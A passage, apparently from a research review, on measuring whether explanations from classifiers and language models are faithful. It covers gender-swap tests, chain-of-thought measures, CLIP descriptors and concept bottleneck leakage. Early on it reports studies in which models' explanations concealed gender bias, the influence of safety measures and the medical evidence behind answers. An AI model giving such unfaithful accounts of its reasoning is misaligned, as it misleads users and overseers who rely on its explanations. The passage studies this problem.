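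The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If gender didn't matter, the model should still have chosen B, who was now a man, more often. But it chose A, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations still never mentioned gender, and one cited candidate A's age and experience as a possible advantage.

Matton and colleagues generalise this into a measure. They define a concept as anything in the question that could have had a different value, such as the candidates' genders or ages. Its effect is the average distance between the model's answers before and after the concept changes:

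effect = average over other values of KL(answers after the change ‖ answers before)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if they are identical. For the swap of genders, the formula gives:

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42

A concept's implied effect is the share of explanations that present it as an influence, which is 0 for gender. Faithfulness is the correlation between the implied and actual effects across all the concepts in a question. It is high when the explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely. Like the other correlation measures, it ignores scale, so a model could mention every concept too seldom and still score well.

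A second language model lists the concepts and writes the altered questions. Estimates from only a few answers to each question would be unreliable, so a statistical model pools results for similar concepts across the dataset. It assumes, for example, that if gender matters in one question about job applicants, it will matter about as much in others, though not always in the same direction.

Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. On questions designed to reveal social bias, they found that some explanations hid the bias and others hid the influence of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which pieces of evidence had influenced the answer.

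This method comes close to testing a claim like "fur, whiskers, and claws" because it covers both the concepts an explanation names and those it omits. It also measures how often the model gives each answer, so it can detect a concept's influence even when the most common answer rarely changes. But it assumes that each concept can change while the others stay the same. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that applying the same approach to breast cancer cases produced medically inconsistent patients. Concepts are even harder to separate in a photograph.

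### Improving one measure may not improve another

Measures of faithfulness also conflict when applied to written explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two published measures to four language models' explanations of their own answers. About half the time, the measures differed on whether an explanation was faithful.

One of the two measures averages three tests, including whether the model's answer changes when someone rewrites its explanation to support a different answer. The other gives the model its rewritten explanation in a new session and checks whether the answer follows the new version. Part of the disagreement between the measures may come from the cut-off applied to the first measure's scores, since Dhaini and colleagues counted only the top quarter of explanations as faithful. If the second measure accepted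 three-quarters, the two would disagree on at least half of the explanations, however well their rankings matched.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, ran a more demanding test. If two measures capture the same property, then training a model to do better on one should also improve the other. They studied chains of thought, which are the steps that a language model writes out before it answers, and used four measures that alter these steps:

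- Cutting the reasoning short before it reaches the answer.
- Inserting a mistake.
- Replacing the reasoning with meaningless symbols.
- Paraphrasing the first part.

In the first three cases, the model's confidence in its original answer should fall if the model used the reasoning. After paraphrasing, its confidence should stay the same, because the meaning hasn't changed. For each question, Sun and colleagues sampled several chains of thought, scored them with one measure, and trained the model to favour the best. Then they checked all the measures.

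Sun and colleagues trained three small models on one of the four measures at a time and tested them on the others, using two training methods and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Training on one measure improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training had no effect on the other measures, about 36 of each 72 would improve by chance, so some of the benefit carries over. But training models to react to inserted mistakes worsened their paraphrasing results in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that these models became more sensitive to all changes, including changes of wording that shouldn't matter.

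A fifth measure alters the model instead of the text. It makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this measure improved the text-based measures more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. A developer who says that a model's explanations have become more faithful still has to specify the measure. Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of their measures is the correct one.

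### Predicting what the model will do

A different approach tests whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. This approach doesn't need a list of concepts or a planted hint, and it provides the best evidence that models' explanations of themselves are informative.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model classified cases from seven datasets, for example by deciding from a short description whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then saw a second case that differed from the first in at most two features. It had to predict the first model's answer to this new case, once without the explanation and once with it. Both cases came from real data, which avoids impossible patients. The measure is the share of the possible improvement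 that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30 per cent.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, all 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but most could have been avoided. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 35.6 per cent, while a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8 per cent.

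Despite the average gain, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. Gains were lowest on such dilemmas, at 6.0 per cent, and highest on diabetes cases, at 42.8 per cent.

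*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether explanations describe the particular model or just any sensible way of answering. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, predictors gained more from the model's own explanation, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The paper takes this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference seems to be real but small. The substitute explanations still provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model being explained.

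*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) similarly compared predictions made with and without explanations, by both people and language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes its results as positive too.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged knowledge in another way and found none. Their system collects surprising behaviour from real conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names must have caused it.

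One study used thousands of experiments with edited prompts to train two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Each learned to predict its own behaviour and the other's. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could after the same training, as it should have if it had private information about itself. Training did improve the predictions, even for kinds of prompts that were not in the training data.

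These results don't flatly contradict each other, because Karvonen and colleagues tested yes-or-no predictions by two small models, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested free explanations by larger ones. The, advantage it found for self-explanations was also slight. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write full explanations of their behaviour. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

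### Testing the claims before the user reads them

A system can also test an explanation before the user reads it and remove whatever fails. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called FAX, in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. In FAX, a language model explains another program's decisions. It drafts an explanation using standard tools such as SHAP and splits the draft into claims. It tests each doubtful claim by editing the input and running the program again. It can keep claims that pass, must rewrite or remove those that fail, and either presents the rest as uncertain or leaves them out.

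The programs play Crafter, a game in which a character gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Kim and colleagues trained three of them with different preferences, such as looking for diamonds or avoiding attacks on monsters. Suppose that, according to the draft, a program made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe.

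Another language model uses the finished explanation to make five predictions, each about what the program will do after a particular change to the game. The score is the share of predictions that are correct. The benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, has 41 scenarios.

| System | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
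| FAX without the testing step | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of testing | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluency was almost useless as a guide to faithfulness. Among the systems that didn't test their claims, the least fluent was the most faithful. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft and revise it made practically no difference, so the improvement came from running the program. Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions failed. The evaluation included no human participants.

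Kim and colleagues also tried FAX on three familiar datasets, on credit, diabetes and reoffending. The language model without tools scored slightly higher than FAX (0.74 against 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5), apparently by drawing on general knowledge of what such classifiers usually rely on. To check this, the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. On the reoffending data, where that feature was the number of prior crimes, the language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.54. The average for FAX hardly changed. A model that has never examined a cat classifier could likewise name fur, whiskers and claws from general knowledge, and would often be right by luck.

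Testing increases the amount of text the language model processes per question from about 14,900 to 38,700 tokens (words or parts of words). It also requires inputs that the system can edit exactly, which is much easier with a game than with a photograph.

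## Classifiers designed to decide by named features

Most of the explanations tested so far came from a heatmap, a second network or the model itself after the classifier had produced a label. The strongest reply to doubts about such explanations is to change the classifier. If it must first score features such as whiskers, and can use only those scores to decide "cat", then "It has whiskers" describes a step in the calculation. Several research groups have built classifiers like this. A tester can check whether the scores measure the features they are named after by changing the feature names or overwriting the scores.

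### How CLIP matches a picture to text

Many of these designs use CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. During training, an algorithm adjusts both encoders on a huge collection of captioned pictures, until each picture's list resembles the list for its own caption more than the lists for other captions. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) calls this contrastive learning and describes how it turns CLIP into a classifier without further training. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a cat.", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt best matches the picture:

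label = the class c with the highest cos(picture, "A photo of a c.")

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies each match by 100 and applies the standard formula given earlier. Suppose a photograph has a match of 0.28 with the cat prompt and 0.23 with the dog prompt. Multiplying by 100 turns this small difference of 0.05 into 5, so the probability of "cat" is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993.

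Used this way, CLIP gives no reason for its choice. But a prompt can contain any text, so a user can also measure how well a picture matches "whiskers".

### Stripes and claws

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, built a classifier on this idea. For each class, they asked the language model GPT-3 which features are useful for recognising it in a photo. The answer is a list of descriptors, short phrases for visible features. For a tiger, these might include its stripes and its claws. The score of class c for picture x is the average match over the class's descriptors:

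s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) × sum of φ(d, x) over all descriptors d in D(c)

D(c) is the list of descriptors, |D(c)| is its length, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's match between a descriptor and the picture. If the matches were 0.30 for stripes and 0.24 for claws, the tiger's score would be 0.27. Because the formula adds the matches, a tiger whose claws are hidden can still get a high score. Dividing by the length keeps a class from scoring higher just because its list is longer.

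Menon and Vondrick call the model "explainable by construction" because it can't produce a label without first estimating how well the image matches each descriptor. A person can find the reason for a label by reading which descriptors matched well. Menon and Vondrick say this would show, for example, that the model labeled an image "tiger" because of the stripes rather than the tail. In contrast, the network built by Hendricks and colleagues wrote its sentences about birds after the label was fixed, so the sentences weren't part of the decision.

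The design also raised accuracy on ImageNet from 58.46 to 62.97 per cent with one version of CLIP, and it let users edit the criteria. GPT-3's descriptors for "wedding" mostly described a groom in a tuxedo. When Menon and Vondrick added clothing such as dashikis and kimonos, the classifier recognised many more weddings from other cultures.

Another test added photographs of two things that became famous after CLIP's training: the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and the word game Wordle. Searching by name alone found almost none of these photographs, while searching by descriptors found them all. CLIP had almost certainly not learned to connect either name with its appearance, so it must have relied on the descriptors.

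GPT-3 wrote its lists without access to the pictures, and some were useless. The list for jackfruit included taste and smell, and the list for Vespa scooters described a wasp, which is what *vespa* means in Italian.

### The name in the prompt

In the main experiments, CLIP compared each picture with phrases that combined a category name with a descriptor, such as "tiger, which has stripes". Menon and Vondrick included the name because many descriptors are relative. A mouse's long tail, for example, is shorter than an elephant's short one. But because the phrase contains the name, a photograph of a tiger would match it fairly well even if "which has stripes" had no effect.

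As a rough model, suppose the class name "tiger" contributes 0.25 to each match and the descriptor contributes up to 0.02. Averaging over ten descriptors leaves the whole 0.25 in the score. The user sees ten bars with labels such as "stripes" and "claws", but nearly all of each bar's height comes from the word "tiger".

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the descriptors contribute by replacing them with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". They used eight collections of pictures, ranging from food to satellite images.

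| What the prompts contained besides the class name | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing more than "A photo of a …" | 57.34 |
| GPT-3's descriptors for the class | 58.56 |
| GPT-3's descriptors drawn at random, the same for every class | 58.16 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| A broad category where one was available, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." | 58.96 |

Using the same descriptors for every class, or random characters, gave most or all of the improvement that the real descriptors gave, even though neither describes how the classes differ. Roth and colleagues think the improvement comes mainly from averaging, since several variations on a class name, whatever they are, give a steadier estimate of what the class looks like than a single prompt does. When they replaced the average with the single best-matching descriptor, accuracy fell, though it should have risen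 if the descriptors' content mattered.

On two other versions of CLIP, accuracy was slightly higher with the real descriptors than with the random ones (69.14 against 68.95 per cent, and 54.77 against 54.20), so the descriptors' content may contribute a little. In Roth and colleagues' tests, plain CLIP reached 62.01 per cent on ImageNet, and descriptors added only 1.1 points. Menon and Vondrick had reported a gain of 4.5 points, probably in large part because they compared their method with a weaker prompt.

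Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, tested Menon and Vondrick's method on the 200 bird species that Hendricks and colleagues had used. When they swapped each descriptor for one from an arbitrary other species, accuracy went from 53.78 to 52.88 per cent. In one example, a photograph of a blue jay kept its label although every descriptor now belonged to some other bird. When they instead kept the right descriptors and removed the species names, accuracy dropped to 5.89 per cent. Replacing the common names with scientific ones, such as *Passerina ciris* for the painted bunting, had a similar effect, because the scientific names are much rarer on the internet.

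The descriptors therefore fail as explanations in both of the ways described in the section on measures of faithfulness. Accuracy barely falls when they are removed from the prompts, but nearly all of it is lost when the prompts contain descriptors without species names. CLIP can still get some information from a descriptor such as "a red beak", since with descriptors alone it is right almost twelve times as often as guessing, which would be right 0.5 per cent of the time.

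The model's arithmetic is explainable by construction, as claimed. The bar for "stripes" correctly shows how well the phrase "tiger, which has stripes" matched the picture. But the bar's label is misleading because it omits "tiger", the word that produced most of the match.

### Red strawberries in black and white

Higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that descriptors describe anything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes this point and proposes also measuring how well a set of descriptors represents the content of the pictures and how familiar its phrases are likely to be from CLIP's training data.

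In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed the class names on ImageNet, and accuracy fell from 59.47 to 15.50 per cent. They blame the way the descriptors are generated. A language model given only the word "strawberry" will describe a typical strawberry, which is red. But ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings, so the descriptor "red" counts against the right answer.

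They propose a method that takes a large pool of phrases, uses CLIP to measure how well each one fits the training pictures of a class, and keeps the best five. For the strawberry sketches it picked phrases such as "heart-shaped" and "dotted". On ImageNet, without class names, the method raised accuracy from 15.50 to 19.40 per cent when the pool consisted of GPT-3's descriptors, so those descriptors already included useful phrases. A larger pool gave 23.80 per cent.

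That is still wrong for three photographs in four. When Gare and colleagues let each class keep its whole ranked list of phrases, and chose the phrases using 16 pictures per class, accuracy reached 45.53 per cent, but nobody could read a list that long as a reason. The approach might also expose shortcuts. If most cats in the training pictures sit on sofas, "on a sofa" could end up on the cat's list, though a language model would never have suggested it.

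Long lists have a less obvious defect, which is that a classifier can do well with them even when the phrases are random words. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. Their classifiers matched each picture with a set of phrases that contained no class names, and a final layer learned how much each match should count for each class. On the 200 bird species, 512 phrases made of random English words did as well as 512 descriptors from GPT-3. With only 64 phrases, the random ones did far worse.

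Yan and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. The version of CLIP they used turns a picture into 512 numbers. Random phrases point in nearly independent directions, so scoring the picture against 512 of them preserves almost all the information in those numbers. The final layer can then learn to recognise the birds from that information, whatever the phrases mean. A high value for "red beak" in such a system may therefore have little to do with beaks. The remedy is to use fewer phrases, and Yan and colleagues reached 60.27 per cent accuracy with 32 well-chosen ones for all 200 species.

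### A bird in twelve parts

Pham and colleagues wanted a classifier that would have to use its words, so they built one, called PEEB, that never receives a species name. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a short description of twelve parts of each species in advance. The cardinal's beak, for instance, is "stout, conical, and orange".
2. PEEB finds the same twelve parts in the photograph, from the crown to the tail.
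3. It compares each part with each species' description of that part and adds up the twelve matches. The species with the highest total wins.

Pham and colleagues trained PEEB on nearly 300,000 photographs of about 11,000 species. On the 200-species test it was right 64.33 per cent of the time, but when they scrambled its descriptions, accuracy fell to 0.88 per cent, close to chance. PEEB's decisions therefore depend on the descriptions, and editing the descriptions can change a decision. PEEB mistook an eastern bluebird, a species missing from its list, for an indigo bunting. The researchers copied the bunting's twelve descriptions, rewrote the ones for the throat and wings to fit the bluebird, and added the result as a new species. PEEB then identified the bird correctly without retraining.

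This is good evidence that PEEB relies on its descriptions, but a reader also wants the phrases to have their ordinary meaning. Pham and colleagues checked the descriptions of 20 species by hand and found factual errors in 45 per cent of them. GPT-4 had described the blue bunting's blue belly as "soft, creamy white", and had used the same phrase for a quail's cinnamon belly and a flycatcher's yellow one. After training on such examples, "creamy white" no longer stands for a colour and is closer to a code that several species share.

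Correcting the descriptions reveals this, but scrambling them doesn't, because scrambling would disrupt arbitrary codes as much as true descriptions. Pham and colleagues report that simply replacing wrong descriptions with right ones did not improve accuracy, because PEEB had learned the wrong ones. They had to look for species where PEEB responded properly to the new text. For the 17 they chose, accuracy rose by an average of 10.8 points.

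Another of their tests shows more clearly whether PEEB uses the phrases for their meaning or only as codes for particular species. They trained a version of PEEB without any photographs of the 200 species and then gave it only the descriptions. If the phrases were only codes, this version should have had to guess, which would score about 0.5 per cent. It scored 17.90 per cent, far above guessing but also far below 64.33. Unfamiliar birds and faulty descriptions would account for some of that loss, but some of it probably reflects phrases that PEEB had learned as labels.

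PEEB can also locate the parts wrongly. In roughly two-thirds of the photographs, the box it drew around the nape missed the point where people had marked the nape, so a reason about the nape may concern the area next to it. PEEB may also give a positive match to a part that is hidden, so the cat with retracted claws would pose the same problem as it did for the slide from 2016.

### Concept bottleneck models

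A concept bottleneck model learns its named features from labelled examples instead of relying on CLIP to understand a phrase. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes its two parts. The concept encoder turns a picture into one value for each concept, which in the simplest version lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the concept is present. The label predictor then computes the class from these values:

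picture → fur 0.99, whiskers 0.97, claws 0.10 → "cat"

Training requires pictures with labels for the concepts as well as the class. The two parts can learn separately, in which case the label predictor practises on the true concept labels. More often they learn together by minimising a combined penalty, in which λ sets the weight of the concepts:

loss = penalty for the wrong class + λ × penalty for the wrong concepts

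This seems to be what a sceptic would ask for. The label predictor receives only concept values, so it can't rely on the class name. The concept labels also tie each value to something a person can see. A user who sees "whiskers 0.97" next to a photograph can check that the whiskers are there, and knows that the number was used in the decision.

### Whiskers at 0.93 and 0.97

The weakness of this design is that the model gives each feature a value between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than whether the feature is present. Suppose a model has to tell Siamese from Persian cats, and its only concepts are fur, whiskers and claws. Every cat in the collection has all three, so a model that used only their presence would be right half the time.

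During training, however, the encoder might come to output a whiskers value of 0.93 for every Siamese and 0.97 for every Persian. A user would read both as "It has whiskers". The label predictor needs only one rule:

raw score for Persian − raw score for Siamese = 200 × (whiskers − 0.95)

The difference is −4 for a Siamese and +4 for a Persian, so the classifier gives the right breed a probability of 98 per cent. Researchers call this leakage, because the value carries information beyond the feature it is named after.

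Ordinary training favors leakage because it lowers the total penalty. The usual penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the right answer. It averages 0.05 for the whiskers value (0.07 for a Siamese and 0.03 for a Persian) and is 0.02 for the breed, so the total with λ = 1 is 0.07. Without leakage, the penalty for the breed alone would be at least 0.69, even if all the concept values were perfect.

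"It is a Persian because it has whiskers" is a worthless reason here, even though the cat does have whiskers and the whiskers value did decide the label. The information in that value that separated the breeds had nothing to do with whiskers. It might have been the shape of the face.

Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. There is task leakage if

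I(concept value; class) > I(true concept label; class)

In the example, the left side is 1 bit, which is enough to decide between two equally common breeds, and the right side is 0. A value can also leak information about other concepts, for instance if the whiskers value reveals the colour of the fur.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Unlike most classifiers, a concept bottleneck model lets a person overwrite a concept's value and see whether the label changes. For example, if bad lighting has led the encoder to give a cat's whiskers a value of 0.10, the person can set it to 1 and have the label predictor recalculate the class. Researchers run this test on whole collections of images, replacing more and more values with the true ones. If the label predictor uses the concepts as an expert would, it should make fewer errors as more values are corrected.

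In the breed example, correcting a feature's value makes the label wrong. Someone looks at a Siamese, sees whiskers, and raises the value from 0.93 to 1. The label predictor's rule then classifies the cat as a Persian. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) also found that correcting several concepts in trained models sometimes increased the error.

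They also criticise how the correction works. The encoder computes a raw number and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and the raw number would have to be infinite to give exactly 1. People usually substitute the 95th percentile of the raw numbers in the data. With the two breeds, a value that high would belong to a Persian, so the "neutral" correction would itself contain the leaked information.

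### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar and colleagues point out that the loss trains each value to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the value from containing other information. In the worst case, they say, a single value could encode the entire picture and still satisfy the training goal.

To measure leakage, they left some features off the concept list and estimated how much the model's values revealed about them beyond what the true concept labels would reveal. They expressed this as a percentage of the original uncertainty, where 0 means no leakage. They also trained a new version with an extra penalty. A small network tries to predict each concept's value from that concept's true label alone, and the penalty grows with the gap between the predicted and actual values. If the model gave values of 0.93 and 0.97 to cats that all have the label "whiskers", the difference would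 increase the penalty.

The table gives results for an ordinary network, a standard concept bottleneck model and the new version with the strongest penalty, in that order.

| Task | Unlisted information in the values (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of an object in a simple synthetic scene | 45.5 / 18.1 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 19.8 / 18.5 / 17.6 | 72.1 / 73.8 / 70.5 |
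| 200 bird species | 3.8 / 3.8 / 2.4 | 77.4 / 77.6 / 73.5 |
| Animal classes | 1.5 / 1.4 / 0.7 | 91.6 / 91.1 / 88.7 |

Leakage is clearest in the synthetic scenes. The listed concepts contain very little information about an object's shape, but the standard model identified the shape correctly every time, so nearly all of its success came through leakage. When the penalty removed the leakage, accuracy fell to 30.1 per cent. The effects were much smaller with photographs. On the birds, the standard model's values held the same small amount of unlisted information as the ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty removed little. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all unlisted information is hard when the pictures are varied, and they regard the loss of accuracy as a sign that the model has stopped using information it shouldn't.

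The penalty did make corrections by hand more useful. At low and medium strength, the version with the penalty gained the most from corrections, except on the animal classes, where there was already little leakage and all the methods gave similar results.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a measure of leakage to training. Their models sort news articles by topic, using the text and a picture. For each concept, the researchers estimate the two amounts of information compared in the definition of task leakage, and penalise the square of the difference. A preliminary study had found more leakage in concepts that the model detected poorly, and that task leakage and leakage between concepts tended to occur together. They report that the new training greatly reduces leakage while matching the accuracy of models without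 a bottleneck.

This result is hard to compare with the trade-off Almudévar and colleagues found, although it sounds better. Moreau and colleagues had no human concept labels. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts, CLIP and a text model scored how well each one fitted an article, and they used these graded scores as the truth. Anything unrelated that affects CLIP's score for a concept therefore counts as part of the concept, and the measure can't detect it as leakage.

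### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list omits "scales", a model restricted to it will struggle to recognise reptiles. Few people would use a classifier that is much less accurate than the alternatives, so in practice the model needs another way to use the missing information.

The paper calls leakage benign if the leaked part supplies whatever the concepts lack for predicting the class ("sufficiency") and the information about each concept is in the part of the model that a person changes when correcting that concept ("localization"). To encourage this, training adds a penalty if the model still predicts the wrong class after all the concepts have been set to their true values.

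The main demonstration uses the 200 bird species and only 22 concepts. One model was trained with the new penalty and received 500 further values without names, through which information could leak. The other had a label predictor trained only on true concept labels, which keeps leakage very low. The leaky model was right 73.31 per cent of the time and the other 47.61 per cent. They recognised the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model gained more from corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, although the leaky model had 522 inputs. Without the new penalty, the overlap was only 2.01.

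These results are a good argument against treating all leakage as harmful, but they don't show that a model's list of reasons is complete. The gap of almost 26 points came through 500 unnamed values, so "It has a red eye and a white neck" may be true of the leaky model and still omit what decided the label. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts prevents any concept-based model, leaky or not, from fully explaining its predictions. It seems that such a list can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species but can fully explain why a model chose a label. If a label predictor receives only 22 concept values and those values carry no other information, they account for its whole output, including its mistakes.

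The unnamed values could also carry shortcuts, such as the presence of a sofa, as easily as any other information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this concern is legitimate but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, later showed that the two conditions don't guarantee what they were meant to. They proved that correcting the concepts can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency fails by an arbitrarily small amount.

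Correcting a named value can make the label predictor's output worse, because the unnamed values stay the same. Suppose an encoder regularly misses the whiskers of cats photographed from the side. The label predictor may have learned that "no whiskers" together with a certain pattern in the unnamed values means a cat. If someone corrects the whiskers value, the label predictor receives a combination that never occurred in its training data.

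People are also unlikely to correct everything. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 helped on average. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the model did worse at one or more stages than it did with no corrections. Adding a penalty for each single correction that makes the model worse reduced this to 51.4 per cent and left accuracy at about 78 per cent. The harm at these stages was mostly slight, and the added penalty cut the worst of it by more than nine-tenths. Still, a person who corrects three of the 50 concepts can't assume that the label has become more reliable.

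### Where the whiskers value comes from

Even if a value contains nothing except "whiskers: yes", the encoder that produced it is an ordinary neural network and may not have relied on whiskers. Espinosa Zarlenga cites earlier studies which found that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it, and that its values may depend on parts of the picture where the concept isn't. Some of this evidence comes from heatmaps, which are unreliable. But if nearly every cat with visible whiskers in the training pictures sits on a sofa, an encoder can learn to output "whiskers: yes" when it detects a sofa.

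The label predictor would then decide by the whiskers value, but the sofa would still be the cause. There would be no leakage by the usual definition as long as the value matched the true label. Correcting the value by hand couldn't reveal the sofa's influence, since the correction bypasses the picture. A tester would have to remove the whiskers from the photograph and see whether the whiskers value falls, or examine the network that computes it.

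## Tests that intervene inside the network

A tester with access to a network's internal numbers can change those instead of editing the photograph. For example, the tester can switch off a unit by setting its output to zero. The photograph remains an ordinary picture of a cat, with no grey box over its muzzle. Testers can also use this method to examine the encoder of a concept bottleneck model.

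Few outsiders can run these tests on a commercial model, because they require access to its internals. Setting a unit to zero may also give later layers an input that never occurred in training, just as covering part of an image with a grey box can give the whole network an unfamiliar input. And units aren't labelled, so someone has to work out which of them, if any, represents whiskers.

### Scrambling the weights

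The crudest intervention destroys everything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used it to test heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights in a trained network's last layer with random numbers, then did the same to each earlier layer in turn, making a new heatmap at each stage. If the heatmap still looks the same at the end, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't show which learned features the network relied on.

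The plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially. Guided Backprop heatmaps hardly changed, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's heatmap by Grad-CAM's. Integrated Gradients heatmaps of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after several stages of scrambling, because the method multiplies its results by the pixel values. But the signs of the heatmap values, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, lost their correlation with the original signs almost immediately.

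Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using a neural network. Guided Backprop's maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. Whiskers are thin, sharp lines, so an edge detector would mark them in almost any clear photograph of a cat, and a viewer could easily take the result as evidence that a classifier relied on them.

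Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned what it means to fail this test. They note that the test photographs mostly show one centred object. Trained and untrained networks may both respond mainly to that object, so their heatmaps should look alike. They built pictures from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, Guided Backprop marked both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so the method passed. They accept the idea behind the test but suspect that a careful version is so easy to pass that it can't show which method is better.

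Passing the scrambling test can be meaningless too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that heatmaps of random noise get nearly perfect scores because no two of them are alike. They also argue that a faithful heatmap must keep some of its pattern when only the top layers change. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the higher layers can't either, so the lake should stay dark in the heatmap before and after the top layers are scrambled. When they covered parts of photographs with blurred patches, Guided Backprop predicted the effects on the network's output clearly better than the gradient or Integrated Gradients.

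*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient. Given Binder and colleagues' argument, "necessary" seems too strong for versions that scramble only the top layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses such a version as one of its diagnostics. The output of one of its own methods barely changed when the last three layers were randomized, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures. The paper attributes this to numbers that grow out of control inside the method.

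### Attaching a word to a unit

Scrambling can discredit a method, but it can't test whether the classifier relied on a particular feature, such as whiskers. For that, a tester needs to find a unit that stands for whiskers. Testers usually run thousands of photographs through the network, collect the ones that activate a unit most strongly, and have a person or a language model describe what they share. If the top photographs all show whiskers, the unit gets the label "whiskers".

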